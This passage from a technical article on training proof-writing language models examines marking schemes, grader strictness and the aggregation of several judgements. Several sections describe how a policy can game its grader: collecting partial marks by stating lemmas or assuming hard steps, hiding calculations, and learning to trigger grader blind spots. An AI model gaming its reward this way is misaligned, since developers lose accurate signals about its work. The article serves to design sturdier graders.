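| Scheme, more marks for less obvious steps | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Scheme, marks for intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Scheme, both ideas combined | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Having a scheme mattered much more than how it divided the marks. Combining the two ideas did worse than either alone, probably because the difficulty of a step depends on the particular solution, while an intermediate result may apply to several. The procedure would be practical in a training run, since most of the work (sorting the solutions, analysing them and writing the schemes) happens once per problem. Only the matching and grading must be repeated for every proof.

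### How a policy could farm a weak scheme

The experts who reviewed Ma and colleagues' generated schemes said the most important fault to fix was that many gave partial credit for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula, even if the submission didn't prove it or show why it mattered. The first mark in the divisor example is of this kind, and that scheme explicitly rules out a deduction for stating the inequality without proof.

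The policy has no access to the marking scheme, so it can't target a particular problem's checkpoints, but training reinforces any habit that earns marks on average over thousands of problems. If schemes often give a mark for stating a relevant result, the policy can learn to open every proof with a list of plausible inequalities and theorems.

Another of QED-Nano's schemes lets a bare formula earn several marks. The problem is to count the pairs of non-crossing lattice paths between certain points, and the answer is 70² − 210 × 15 = 1,750. The scheme gives 1 mark for the total number of pairs (4,900), 1 for writing down the right product to subtract, 1 for evaluating it (3,150) and 1 for the final answer. A submission containing only this line of arithmetic earns 4 marks, or 3 after a deduction for giving no justification. A lenient grader might also count the formula as the required set-up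 of a determinant, which is worth 2 more marks, for a total of 5.

Qu and colleagues' grading prompt works against this by allowing credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it. But the grader, GPT-OSS-20B, then has two conflicting instructions, and the outcome depends on which one it follows. It is safer to write the requirement into the checkpoint itself. In the divisor example, the checkpoint for the first mark would then read "proves" instead of "states or proves".

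The experts also found that generated schemes tie partial credit to the steps of the official solution. On problem 1 of the 2024 USEMO, the generated schemes spread the marks over those steps, whereas Chen's scheme gave partial marks according to how strong a bound the contestant had proved, by whatever method. A policy could exploit the generated schemes by learning how official solutions usually begin and reproducing those openings on problems it can't finish. It would also learn to avoid unusual methods, because a half-finished unusual proof earns less than a half-finished official one.

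To address this fault, the experts suggested telling the model to include marks for weaker results in the scheme, for example up to 4 marks for proving a bound and 2 for proving a weaker one. The RefGrader version that gives marks for intermediate results is similar.

A policy can also earn partial credit by assuming the hard part of a proof. QED-Nano's geometry example gives 4 marks for proving that two points are isogonal conjugates and 3 for finishing the proof with a standard theorem. A submission that assumes the first result without proving it can still earn the last 3 marks, nearly half the total. The scheme caps the marks for this shortcut, but the cap is also 3, so it doesn't lower the score.

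Finally, the experts complained that several schemes deducted marks for minor calculation errors, although Ma and colleagues had told the model not to do this. Such deductions cause false rejections. They also reward the policy for hiding its calculations, since a grader can't find an arithmetic slip in a step written only as "a routine computation gives". Schemes that penalize small errors therefore need to penalize skipped work just as firmly. One of the grading prompts that Qu and colleagues tried, from a collection of human-marked proofs called the Open Proof Corpus, does this. It treats a small, easily fixed calculation error as minor, usually deducting one or two marks, and the omission of long algebra as a major mistake.

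### When partial marks are worth more than a proof

Partial credit can steer the policy away from complete proofs even when the marking scheme is faultless and every mark is correct. In an invented example, the policy has two ways of approaching hard problems. The safe way reliably earns 3 marks out of 7 but never finishes the proof, while the ambitious way proves the theorem 20% of the time and otherwise scores 0. If the reward is the mark divided by 7, the safe way earns 3/7 ≈ 0.43 on average and the ambitious way earns 0.20, so training favours the safe way. The ambitious way would have to succeed more than 43% of the time to earn a higher average reward.

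Group relative policy optimization produces this result even though it gives the complete proof the largest advantage. In a group of five safe and five ambitious proofs, where one ambitious proof succeeds, the mean reward is (5 × 0.43 + 1)/10 ≈ 0.31. The complete proof has an advantage of +0.69 and the four failed attempts have −0.31 each, so the ambitious proofs' advantages sum to −0.57. The five safe proofs have +0.11 each, which sums to +0.57. If only marks of 6 or 7 earn a reward, the mean is 0.1, and the advantages sum to 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 for the ambitious proofs and −0.5 for the safe ones.

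The table shows the average reward under each of several ways to reduce the value of unfinished work. A further column gives the average reward for a harder problem, on which the ambitious approach succeeds only 5% of the time.

| Reward rule | Always 3 marks | 7 marks in 20% of attempts | 7 marks in 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark ÷ 7 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| (Mark ÷ 7)² | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
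| Mark ÷ 7, plus a bonus of 1.5 for a mark of 6 or 7 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Mark ÷ 7, with unfinished proofs capped at 1 mark | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 for a mark of 6 or 7, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

All four alternatives favour the ambitious way when it succeeds 20% of the time, though squaring the reward only barely favours it. When it succeeds 5% of the time, only the last rule favours it. The capped rule gives the same rewards as IMO-ProofBench's four-mark scale in this example, so that scale would also favour the safe way on the harder problem.

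Under the strict threshold, the policy learns nothing from a group in which no proof reaches 6 marks. With groups of 16, this happens about 3% of the time when each attempt has a 20% chance of success, 44% at 5%, and 85% at 1%. Partial credit is meant to avoid such sparse signals, which is why Qu and colleagues chose detailed marks. It helps if the steps that earn marks are steps towards a full proof, but does harm when the policy can earn them without getting closer to one, such as by stating lemmas or assuming the main claim.

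A threshold also makes a single false acceptance more harmful, since the accepted proof may be the only one in its group with any reward. However, graders may be most reliable near the threshold. The RefGrader study found that all its versions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro grader separated proofs worth 6 or 7 from the rest quite well. The simplest version almost never gave a mark below 3, even to proofs with no progress. A threshold at 6 ignores differences between low marks, which is where that grader was worst.

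A developer could give partial credit while complete proofs are rare, then raise the threshold as the policy improves. For future work, Qu and colleagues similarly suggest gradually tightening the penalties in the marking schemes during training, or using stricter rewards. They did not test this, so the argument for any of these rules in proof training still relies on calculations like those above.

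### What QED-Nano gained from its schemes

Qu and colleagues used such marks to train QED-Nano. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 2025 model, and trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues collected 7,500 of its proofs for about 4,300 problems. Training on a smaller set with one correct proof per problem worked better than training on all 7,500.

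The second stage was reinforcement learning on the filtered problems, with GPT-OSS-20B's marks as the reward. In the basic set-up, a proof could take up to 50,000 tokens. For the final run, Qu and colleagues split the policy's work into several shorter rounds and passed a summary of its progress from each round to the next.

The table gives average scores in percent on two sets of proof problems and one set of problems with final answers. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs.

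| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with extended search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

Fine-tuning raised the scores by 19.1, 13.8 and 1.7 points, and reinforcement learning then added 0.5, 11.6 and 10.0. On IMO-ProofBench, almost all of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate a much larger one, and the half-point from reinforcement learning is well within the noise. The highest scores depend on a search procedure that writes many proofs, combines them over several rounds and uses about 2 million tokens per problem, roughly 22 times as many as a single attempt.

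The difference between the results on the two proof benchmarks is somewhat suspicious. ProofBench is Ma and colleagues' dataset, so its marking schemes come from the same method as those used in training. IMO-ProofBench uses the four-mark scale, which gives only 1 mark for partial progress. A policy that had learned to collect partial marks without completing more proofs would improve on ProofBench and hardly at all on IMO-ProofBench, which is the pattern in the table.

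The result on IMO-AnswerBench counts against this explanation. The score rose by 10 points, although only the final answer matters on that benchmark and the training set contained no answer-only questions. The policy seems to have become better at solving problems as well.

Some of that improvement may have little to do with the marking schemes. After fine-tuning, the model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and early in reinforcement learning around 60% of its attempts exceeded that limit. An unfinished attempt can't score well on any benchmark, so learning to finish within the limit would raise all three scores. Qu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning shortened the responses. They don't compare their 0 to 7 reward with a pass-or-fail one, so we can't tell from the table how much the partial marks contributed.

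A pass-or-fail reward might have been feasible for this run. Qu and colleagues found that only 2 to 3% of the training problems had no successful attempt in 16, though they don't give the mark that counted as a success. If it was close to full marks, a pass-or-fail reward would have left few groups without a signal.

### A mark out of 7 or a single verdict

The main evidence for detailed marks comes from Ma and colleagues' test of best-of-16 selection, with o3 on problems from 2025. Human graders gave the proofs picked by ProofGrader an average of 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a grader that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect". Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and perfect selection.

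This comparison favours detailed marks in two ways. On the 15 problems where none of the 16 proofs is correct, an accurate binary grader would reject them all and have no basis for choosing. ProofGrader also had a reference solution, a marking scheme and repeated runs, whereas Ma and colleagues describe the binary grader that produced the 2.48 as naive. The gap therefore reflects the extra information as well as the finer scale.

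In the NVIDIA study, Mahdavi and colleagues mainly measured how often the chosen proof was correct, and distinguishing a 2-point proof from a 4-point one does not improve that measure.

The right standard for training depends on how often the policy succeeds. A reliable verdict is enough to reinforce correct proofs when a group of attempts contains a few. If every attempt in the group fails, only detailed marks can distinguish the attempts, and the policy then learns whatever earns partial credit.

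The grader's output and the reward can take different forms. A developer can have the grader follow a marking scheme and give a mark out of 7, but reward only proofs marked above a threshold. Asking a strong grader for a verdict first may make its marks less accurate. When Ma and colleagues had o3 decide whether a proof was correct and list its mistakes before marking it, o3's average marking error on their fixed set rose from 0.96 to 1.07. The same procedure helped the weaker o4-mini, whose marking error fell from 1.37 to 1.25.

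The choice of threshold depends partly on how well people agree. Ma and colleagues' experts sorted proofs into four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) and fully correct (7). When two experts disagreed, they had to settle on a band, and on the exact mark for a 0 or a 7. A threshold at 6 splits the "nearly complete" band, where the exact mark is partly a matter of judgement. A threshold at 7 matches a boundary that the experts had to agree on, but it gives no reward to proofs with one small, repairable slip, such as the false bound in the divisor problem.

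## Setting how strict the grader is

Raising the pass mark from 6 to 7 makes a grader stricter. A strict grader withholds marks over small doubts about a proof, and a lenient one overlooks them. Developers can adjust the strictness of a single grader through:

- the wording of the prompt, which can ask for an overall opinion or tell the grader to hunt for errors
- the treatment of unproved steps, which can fail a proof, cost it a mark or go unpenalized
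- the pass mark, for a grader that only labels proofs correct or incorrect
- the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers
- the mapping from marks to reward, such as the thresholds in the previous section.

Taking several judgements of each proof can also raise strictness, depending on the rule that combines them.

### One grader under three prompts

In the NVIDIA study, Mahdavi and colleagues tested three prompts that treat gaps in a proof differently:

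- The general prompt comes from a benchmark for finding errors in step-by-step solutions. It tells the grader to check each step and stop at the first error, but doesn't define how much justification a step needs.
- The OPC prompt comes from the Open Proof Corpus. It sets the pass mark at 5 out of 7 and lists faults that should fail a proof, such as calling a non-obvious step trivial, omitting long algebra or citing an obscure theorem.
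- The GIMO prompt comes from an olympiad-solving system that Huang and Yang (2025) built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepts a proof "only if every step is rigorously justified" and forbids the grader to repair what it finds. If a step lacks justification but may be true, the grader records the gap, assumes the step and keeps checking.

The table gives the grader's precision, then the share of correct proofs it accepted. The graders are 2025 models, the proofs come from fixed sets, and each verdict is the majority of five judgements.

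| Grader and prompt | 204 competition proofs | 429 proofs from Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general | 18%, 99.9% | 33%, 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, OPC | 23%, 100% | 39%, 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GIMO | 58%, 87% | 76%, 56% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, general | 20%, 95% | 38%, 82% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, OPC | 21%, 96% | 42%, 89% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, GIMO | 55%, 84% | 73%, 61% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, general | 42%, 95% | 68%, 67% |
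| GPT-OSS-120B, OPC | 46%, 99% | 74%, 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GIMO | 94%, 45% | 95%, 26% |

Switching Qwen3-30B-A3B from the general prompt to GIMO tripled its precision on the 204 proofs. The figures imply that it accepted about a seventh as many flawed proofs but rejected 13% of the correct ones. Two variants of the GIMO prompt gave nearly the same result. The grader's output averaged about 8,500 tokens under both prompts, so it didn't reason for longer with GIMO.

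The same wording had a much harsher effect on GPT-OSS-120B. About 22% of the 429 proofs are correct, which makes it possible to estimate how many flawed proofs each grader accepted. Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted 91% of correct proofs and 40% of flawed ones with the OPC prompt, and 56% and 5% with GIMO. The difference between the two rates, which sets the speed of learning if error rates stay constant, was 51 points with both prompts. GIMO is clearly better for this grader because it leaves the policy far fewer errors to exploit. GPT-OSS-120B went from 79% and 8% with OPC to 26% and 0.4% with GIMO, so the difference fell from 71 points to 26. A prompt that suits one grader can be far too strict for another, so a developer who changes the grader model needs to test the prompt again.

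Part of the low precision under the OPC prompt comes from a mismatch in pass marks. Mahdavi and colleagues counted a score of 6 or 7 as correct on the 429 proofs, while the prompt tells the grader to accept a 5. A grader that followed the prompt perfectly would therefore be marked wrong whenever it accepted a proof that deserved a 5.

A stricter prompt also doesn't make a grader much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues had the graders judge solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer. With the OPC prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted 67% of the solutions with right answers and about 44% of the others. With the stricter GIMO prompt, it accepted 16% and about 8%. Its precision rose only from 60% to 65%, which is within the noise, so the stricter prompt mostly made it reject more solutions of both kinds. Some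 of those rejections may have been deserved, because a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. But GPT-OSS-120B with the GIMO prompt accepted only 2% of the solutions with right answers, and a policy could learn very little from such a grader.

Training the grader can override the prompt. After Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on human verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus, its results on the 204 proofs were similar with either prompt. It had 54% precision and accepted 95% of correct proofs with the OPC prompt, compared with 50% and 96% with the GIMO prompt. Training made the grader with the OPC prompt stricter and the one with the GIMO prompt more lenient, presumably because both moved towards the human markers' standard.

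### Measuring a grader by the differences between its marks

To choose QED-Nano's grading prompt, Qu and colleagues used the same error measure as in their test of reference solutions. For each problem, they subtracted the grader's mean mark from each of its marks, did the same with the reference marks, and compared the results:

error = average of |(g − ḡ) − (h − h̄)|

Here g is the grader's mark, h is the reference mark, and ḡ and h̄ are their means over the solutions to the same problem.

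Suppose human markers give marks of 7, 3, 1 and 1 to four proofs of the same problem. The table compares three imaginary graders, each wrong by one mark on average.

| Grader | Marks | Distance from the mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 7, 3, 1, 1 | +4, 0, −2, −2 | |
| One mark too harsh throughout | 6, 2, 0, 0 | +4, 0, −2, −2 | 0 |
| Generous to the weakest proofs | 7, 3, 3, 3 | +3, −1, −1, −1 | 1 |
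| Too cautious with high marks | 4, 2, 1, 1 | +2, 0, −1, −1 | 1 |

GRPO first subtracts the group mean, so the harsh grader produces the same advantages as the human markers. A grader could be harsh on geometry and generous on algebra without affecting training, because GRPO only compares proofs of the same problem. All three graders would score equally badly on plain marking error.

The measure doesn't perfectly match GRPO, which in its original version divides by the standard deviation. The cautious grader has an error of 1, but it spaces the proofs in the same proportions as the human markers, so GRPO would give identical advantages for both. Harshness also stops being a constant shift once marks reach 0. If the harsh grader took off another mark, its marks would be 5, 1, 0 and 0, and the distances would shrink. The problem is bigger with a pass mark. If only a 6 or 7 earns a reward, taking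 off that extra mark leaves the group with no successes instead of one. The measure therefore suits a reward proportional to the mark, as in QED-Nano, but is a poor guide when the reward has a threshold.

Qu and colleagues tested five prompts on 438 solutions that human judges had marked for MathArena. The solutions covered 22 problems. The grader was GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model, at medium reasoning effort, and every prompt included the marking scheme.

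| Prompt | How it tells the grader to mark | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBench, strict version | Follow the scheme and penalize omitted steps | 1.21 |
| GIMO | Report every error and gap, then add up the marks | 1.36 |
| ProofBench | Use the scheme as advice | 1.43 |
| Simple | Compare the proof with the scheme | 1.56 |
| OPC | Follow the scheme exactly and punish skipped steps | 1.57 |

The two ProofBench prompts are adapted from Ma and colleagues and differ in only a few lines. Under the ordinary prompt, the grader should not deduct marks for a step that a different method doesn't need, while under the strict prompt it should penalize omitted steps automatically. Lowering every mark by the same amount wouldn't change the measure, so the strict prompt must have improved it from 1.43 to 1.21 by making the differences between marks more like those of the human judges.

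However, a stricter prompt does not guarantee more accurate grading. The OPC prompt is also strict and did worst, although the comparison has no error bars. The winning prompt is also inconsistent, because it includes an instruction to give full credit to valid alternative methods. If the grader applies the automatic penalty instead, it will mark down correct proofs that use a different method.

More reasoning effort made little difference in the test of reference solutions, so Qu and colleagues trained with medium effort, which is faster and cheaper.

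### The price of rejecting too much

With a pass-or-fail reward, a stricter grader leaves more groups with no success to learn from. If the grader accepts a share a of the policy's proofs, and acceptances are independent, the chance of such an empty group among 16 proofs is

(1 − a)¹⁶.

With 16 proofs per problem, 44% of groups contain no accepted proof at an acceptance rate of 5%, and 61% contain none at 3%. A stricter prompt that lowers the rate from 5% to 3% therefore reduces the share of useful groups from 56% to 39%. The policy would have to write 27 proofs per problem to bring the share with no accepted proof back to 44%.

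The average acceptance rate can understate how many groups contain no accepted proof. If the policy's acceptance rate is 10% on half of the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 5%, but 59% of the groups contain no accepted proof. Some algorithms, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discard groups whose rewards are all equal. This avoids wasting an update on them, but the developer has already spent compute on generating and grading the proofs.

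Having few empty groups can also be a bad sign. The next table applies GPT-OSS-120B's estimated error rates on the 429 proofs to a hypothetical policy that writes correct proofs 5% of the time. It assumes that the rates carry over to training and that errors are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

| Groups of 16 proofs | Perfect grader | OPC prompt | GIMO prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
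| No accepted proof | 44% | 14% | 76% |
| At least one correct proof accepted | 56% | 47% | 19% |
| At least one flawed proof accepted | 0% | 71% | 6% |

The OPC prompt leaves fewer empty groups than a perfect grader would, but only because it accepts flawed proofs in groups that should be empty. The GIMO prompt nearly eliminates this error, but it also removes more than half of the groups with a usable correct proof.

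False rejections may do the most harm on problems the policy rarely solves. Gupta and Joshi report that a grader working without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. If the policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time and the grader rejects half of those solutions but accepts no flawed ones, about two-thirds of the groups will contain no accepted solution.

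False rejections can also affect the end result of a finite training run. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on problems with final answers in which a rule-based checker often rejected correct answers. The policy scored 51.8 when trained with that checker and 54.5 when the researchers corrected the false rejections.

A group with no accepted proofs leaves the policy unchanged, and a later attempt at the same problem may succeed, whereas a false acceptance reinforces a flaw in the policy's proofs. But a grader can be too strict, because a policy that almost never receives a reward can't improve.

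### Whether the grader's mistakes average out

People disagree about how strict a grader should be partly because they disagree about how much grading error training can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that training can tolerate some error. They trained Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, on 374 short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the results of the unit tests that supplied the reward. In the main experiment, they reversed all the results for a group of attempts with probability p, with a new random draw each time a problem came up.

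The score on 90 validation problems was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 1 point of that for p up to 20%, but was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and much lower from 40% on. Because there were so few problems and runs, the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points.

The mathematics explains why so much noise did so little damage. Reversing every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage A, so the expected advantage is

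(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 20%, the average update still points in the right direction and is 60% as large as it would be without noise. Noise applied to individual attempts did more harm. With p = 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversals of whole groups and 0.900 without noise.

Results vary widely in other studies of random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. In another study they cite, independent random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

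None of these results shows that training tolerates a lenient proof grader. Plesner and colleagues tested unequal rates of false acceptance and false rejection, but applied each error to the whole group. When a false acceptance occurs without a false rejection, every attempt in the group passes, so all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group. A real grader might instead pass one flawed proof in a group and fail the other fifteen. Plesner and colleagues say that their experiment can't show whether precision or recall should be preferred, and that it doesn't cover persistent blind spots.

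They also trained the policy with language models as judges, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. This setup is closer to proof grading. With a 30B judge, the validation score peaked at 0.871 and barely declined. With a 4B judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end, although the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passed tests, but the smaller one had lower precision. The policy seems to have exploited the smaller judge's false acceptances, though there was only one run with each judge and the study didn't isolate the cause.

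The opposing view is that systematic false acceptances don't average out, because the policy can learn to trigger them. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one altered checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, the policy had learned to produce these near misses, so the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer.

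Moya and colleagues describe how such errors can reinforce themselves. In their idealized model, accepted flawed responses contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all acceptances, so as that share grows, training pushes more strongly towards them. The growth can stop if learning to write correct responses also makes the accepted flawed ones less likely. Rewarding careful proofs could discourage bluffs if careful reasoning and bluffing are quite different habits. But if a flawed proof differs from a correct one only in a single false lemma, rewarding correct proofs may make the flawed version more likely too.

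These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Real proof graders make both random errors, which a policy can't learn to cause, and errors that it can. A simple calculation with GRPO's advantages indicates how strict the grader has to be about a flaw that the policy can produce at will. A type of flawed proof has a positive average advantage only if the grader accepts it more often than the average proof in its group. A flaw that passes 10% of the time will therefore spread on problems where 5% of proofs earn a reward, and die out where half of them do. Consistent with this, Gupta and Joshi report that the policy in Egashira and colleagues' experiments didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The grader doesn't have to catch every instance of a flaw, but it has to catch almost all of them on problems that the policy rarely solves.

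### A strict loop that lowered answer scores

A strict standard can also make a model's work look more rigorous without making it more accurate. Qu and colleagues saw this when they tried several search procedures with the finished QED-Nano. One, taken from DeepSeekMath-V2, uses prompts that require rigorous proofs and has the model write several solutions, evaluate each repeatedly and rewrite the best ones using the criticisms.

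This loop raised QED-Nano's average grade on IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 54%, using 17 times as many tokens as a single attempt. But it lowered the score on the final-answer problems of IMO-AnswerBench from 66.3% to 58.3%. Qu and colleagues explain that good solutions to such problems often skip details or make reasonable simplifying assumptions. The loop rejected those solutions and replaced them with ones that seemed more rigorous but were sometimes less accurate.

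The result depended on the model. The same loop raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the answer problems from 61.5% to 69.8%, perhaps because that model was better at judging or repairing its own solutions. Neither model was being trained, so this is evidence about search and not about rewards. The same risk exists in training, though, because a grader that penalizes every visible gap encourages the policy to replace a sound shortcut with a long argument it can't carry out correctly.

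### Tightening the grader as the policy improves

A developer can change the strictness during a run. Qu and colleagues propose tightening the marking schemes or the reward during training, though this is untested. A developer could also switch from a prompt like OPC to one like GIMO.

The empty-group calculation supports starting with a lenient grader. With GPT-OSS-120B's estimated error rates, the GIMO prompt leaves 76% of groups empty when 5% of the policy's proofs are correct, but only 26% when 30% are. The loss of signal therefore becomes more acceptable as the policy improves.

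But if the grader's error rates stay the same, the need for strictness also declines as the prover improves. Under the OPC prompt, the share of accepted proofs that are correct would rise from 34% to 81% over the same improvement. Exploiting flaws also raises reward the most early on, when honest attempts rarely succeed. On this reasoning, the grader should be strict at the start, even though strictness does the most harm then.

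The case for tightening later therefore depends on whether the policy's flaws become harder to detect during training. Gupta and Joshi's comparison of generators provides some evidence that they do. The grader accepted far more of the flawed responses from stronger models, and a policy may change in the same direction as it trains.

Tightening the grader too late may have little effect. Suppose the policy has learned under a lenient grader to skip the same difficult step in all 16 proofs in a group. A new two-mark penalty for the omission would lower every mark by two, and because GRPO subtracts the group's mean mark, the training signal would not change. The policy can learn from the penalty only if some proofs in the group still include the step. A developer should therefore introduce the penalty while the flaw is still uncommon, or first fine-tune the policy on proofs without the flaw.

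The reward curve is a poor guide to when to make the grader stricter. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses. A stricter prompt adds judgements that are not in that record, but the developer still has to check whether they are better. One way is to grade the same batch of recent proofs with the current prompt and the stricter one, then have experts mark the proofs on which the verdicts differ. The stricter prompt is worth adopting if most of the newly rejected proofs are flawed, but if many of them are correct, it will mainly produce more empty groups.

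## Combining several judgements of one proof

A language model samples its reasoning at random, so it can pass a proof on one reading and fail it on the next. A developer can ask for several judgements of the same proof and combine them into one reward using an *aggregation rule*. The choice of rule affects how strict the grader is, even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

Take a proof that receives 7, 7, 2, 7 and 6 marks from five judgements, with a pass mark of 6.

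- The *mean* is 5.8, and the *median* (the middle mark) is 7.
- A *majority* vote takes the most common mark, which is 7. For pass-or-fail verdicts it takes the side with more votes, and four of the five judgements pass this proof.
- The *minimum mark* is 2.
- The *any-reject rule* fails the proof because one judgement put it below the pass mark. Papers also call this pessimistic verification.
- *Unanimity* depends on what the judgements have to agree about. If all five must accept before the proof passes, it is the any-reject rule under another name. If all five must reject before the proof fails, it is the most lenient rule here. A developer can also reward only proofs on which all five agree and drop the others from training.

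The right rule for this proof depends on whether the score of 2 was a mistake or was based on a real error that the other four judgements missed.

### If the errors are independent

Let each judgement catch the flaw in a flawed proof 40% of the time and wrongly reject a correct proof 3% of the time, independently of the others. Under the any-reject rule, a flawed proof passes only if all five judgements miss the flaw, which has probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08. A correct proof passes with probability 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. Under a majority vote, at least three judgements have to find the flaw:

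10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

The last column of the table gives the precision when 5% of the policy's proofs are correct.

| Rule | Flawed proofs caught | Correct proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 40% | 97% | 8% |
| Majority of five | 32% | over 99.9% | 7% |
| Any-reject, five judgements | 92% | 86% | 37% |
| Fail only if all five reject | 1% | nearly 100% | 5% |

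The majority vote catches fewer flaws here than a single judgement, because each judgement is more likely to miss the flaw than to find it and voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. With eleven judgements, the majority catches 25% of the flaws. Voting helps with flaws that a single judgement catches more than half the time.

Averaging the five verdicts reduces noise in the reward, but a flawed proof still gets 0.60 on average, the same as it would from a single verdict.

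The any-reject rule rejects more correct proofs as judgements are added. With eleven judgements, it catches 99.6% of flawed proofs but accepts only 72% of correct ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed proofs sets the speed of learning when error rates are constant. In this example, that gap is widest at six judgements. The rule also needs a grader that rarely rejects correct proofs. If each judgement wrongly rejected 15% of correct proofs instead of 3%, the rule would accept only 44% of them with five judgements.

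### If some flaws are blind spots

Independence is the weak point of this calculation. Suppose instead that 20% of flawed proofs contain a *blind spot*, a kind of flaw that the grader misses every time, and that each judgement catches the other flaws half the time. A single judgement still catches 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of flawed proofs, so an audit with one judgement per proof could not tell this grader from the previous one. But five judgements under the any-reject rule now catch

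0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 78%,

and no number of judgements can catch more than 80%.

The 80% also holds only for the proofs the policy writes at the start of training. After five judgements, about 89% of the flawed proofs that still pass have a flaw in the grader's blind spot, compared with a third after one judgement. Training then rewards almost no other flaws. If proofs with blind-spot flaws grow from 20% to 60% of the policy's flawed proofs, five judgements catch 39% of all flawed proofs instead of 78%.

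The any-reject rule can speed this up. On a problem where every attempt is flawed, the average reward is 0.60 with one judgement and about 0.23 with five, because the rule catches ordinary flaws much more often. A proof whose flaw is in the grader's blind spot gets a reward of 1 either way, so its average advantage (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) rises from +0.40 to +0.78. In an extreme case, a grader accepts a response with no content every time, and no vote among its own judgements will reject it.

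The any-reject rule rejects fewer correct proofs when the grader's mistakes recur on the same proofs. If the grader wrongly rejected the same 3% of correct proofs every time, the rule would accept the other 97% however many times the grader judged them.

### How far judges' errors coincide

The natural remedy is to add a grader with different blind spots, by using another model family or prompt. Suppose two graders each have blind spots covering 20% of flaws. If the blind spots are independent, the graders share only 4% of flaws as blind spots, and the most they can catch rises from 80% alone to 96% together. If three-quarters of the blind spots coincide, they share 15%, and the most they can catch together is 85%.

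Measurements from other tasks are closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines a panel of nine language models that assigned labels such as "contradiction" to 1,000 items. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally reliable:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

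As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited panel with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. The any-reject rule depends more on how often all the judges are wrong at once. That happened on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. About half of these shared errors came from choosing "contradiction" too readily.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges that chose the better of two responses. The ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges in the main test, and to 3.36 and 2.89 on two other datasets. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Model family made a measurable difference on one dataset, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges there.

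Neither study involved proofs, so proof graders could be more diverse than these studies suggest, or less. The closest evidence is that GPT-5 repeatedly accepted flawed olympiad proofs, but this can't show whether another model would have made the same mistakes.

In the NVIDIA study, Mahdavi and colleagues tested mixed panels on proofs more directly. For each of 60 problems, they had several 2025 models score eight proofs by o4-mini, averaged the scores across models, and picked the proof with the highest average. The panels generally did no better than the best single judge. The exception was a panel that included an 8-billion-parameter model trained on human verdicts from the same collection of proofs. That model probably helped because the test proofs resembled its training data. More judgements from the same model helped at first, but the benefit levelled off at about 20 to 30 judgements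 per proof.

This is evidence against averaging a strong judge with weaker ones. It is only weak evidence on whether a weaker judge sometimes finds a flaw that the strong one always misses, because averaging would mostly hide that objection. The any-reject rule would keep the objection, but it would also keep every judge's false rejections. With the strict GIMO prompt, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 26% of the correct proofs in one of NVIDIA's test sets, so an any-reject panel that included it could accept at most 26% of them. A new judge therefore needs to be tested both for the additional flaws it catches and for the additional correct proofs it rejects.

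### Majority voting and the any-reject rule on olympiad proofs

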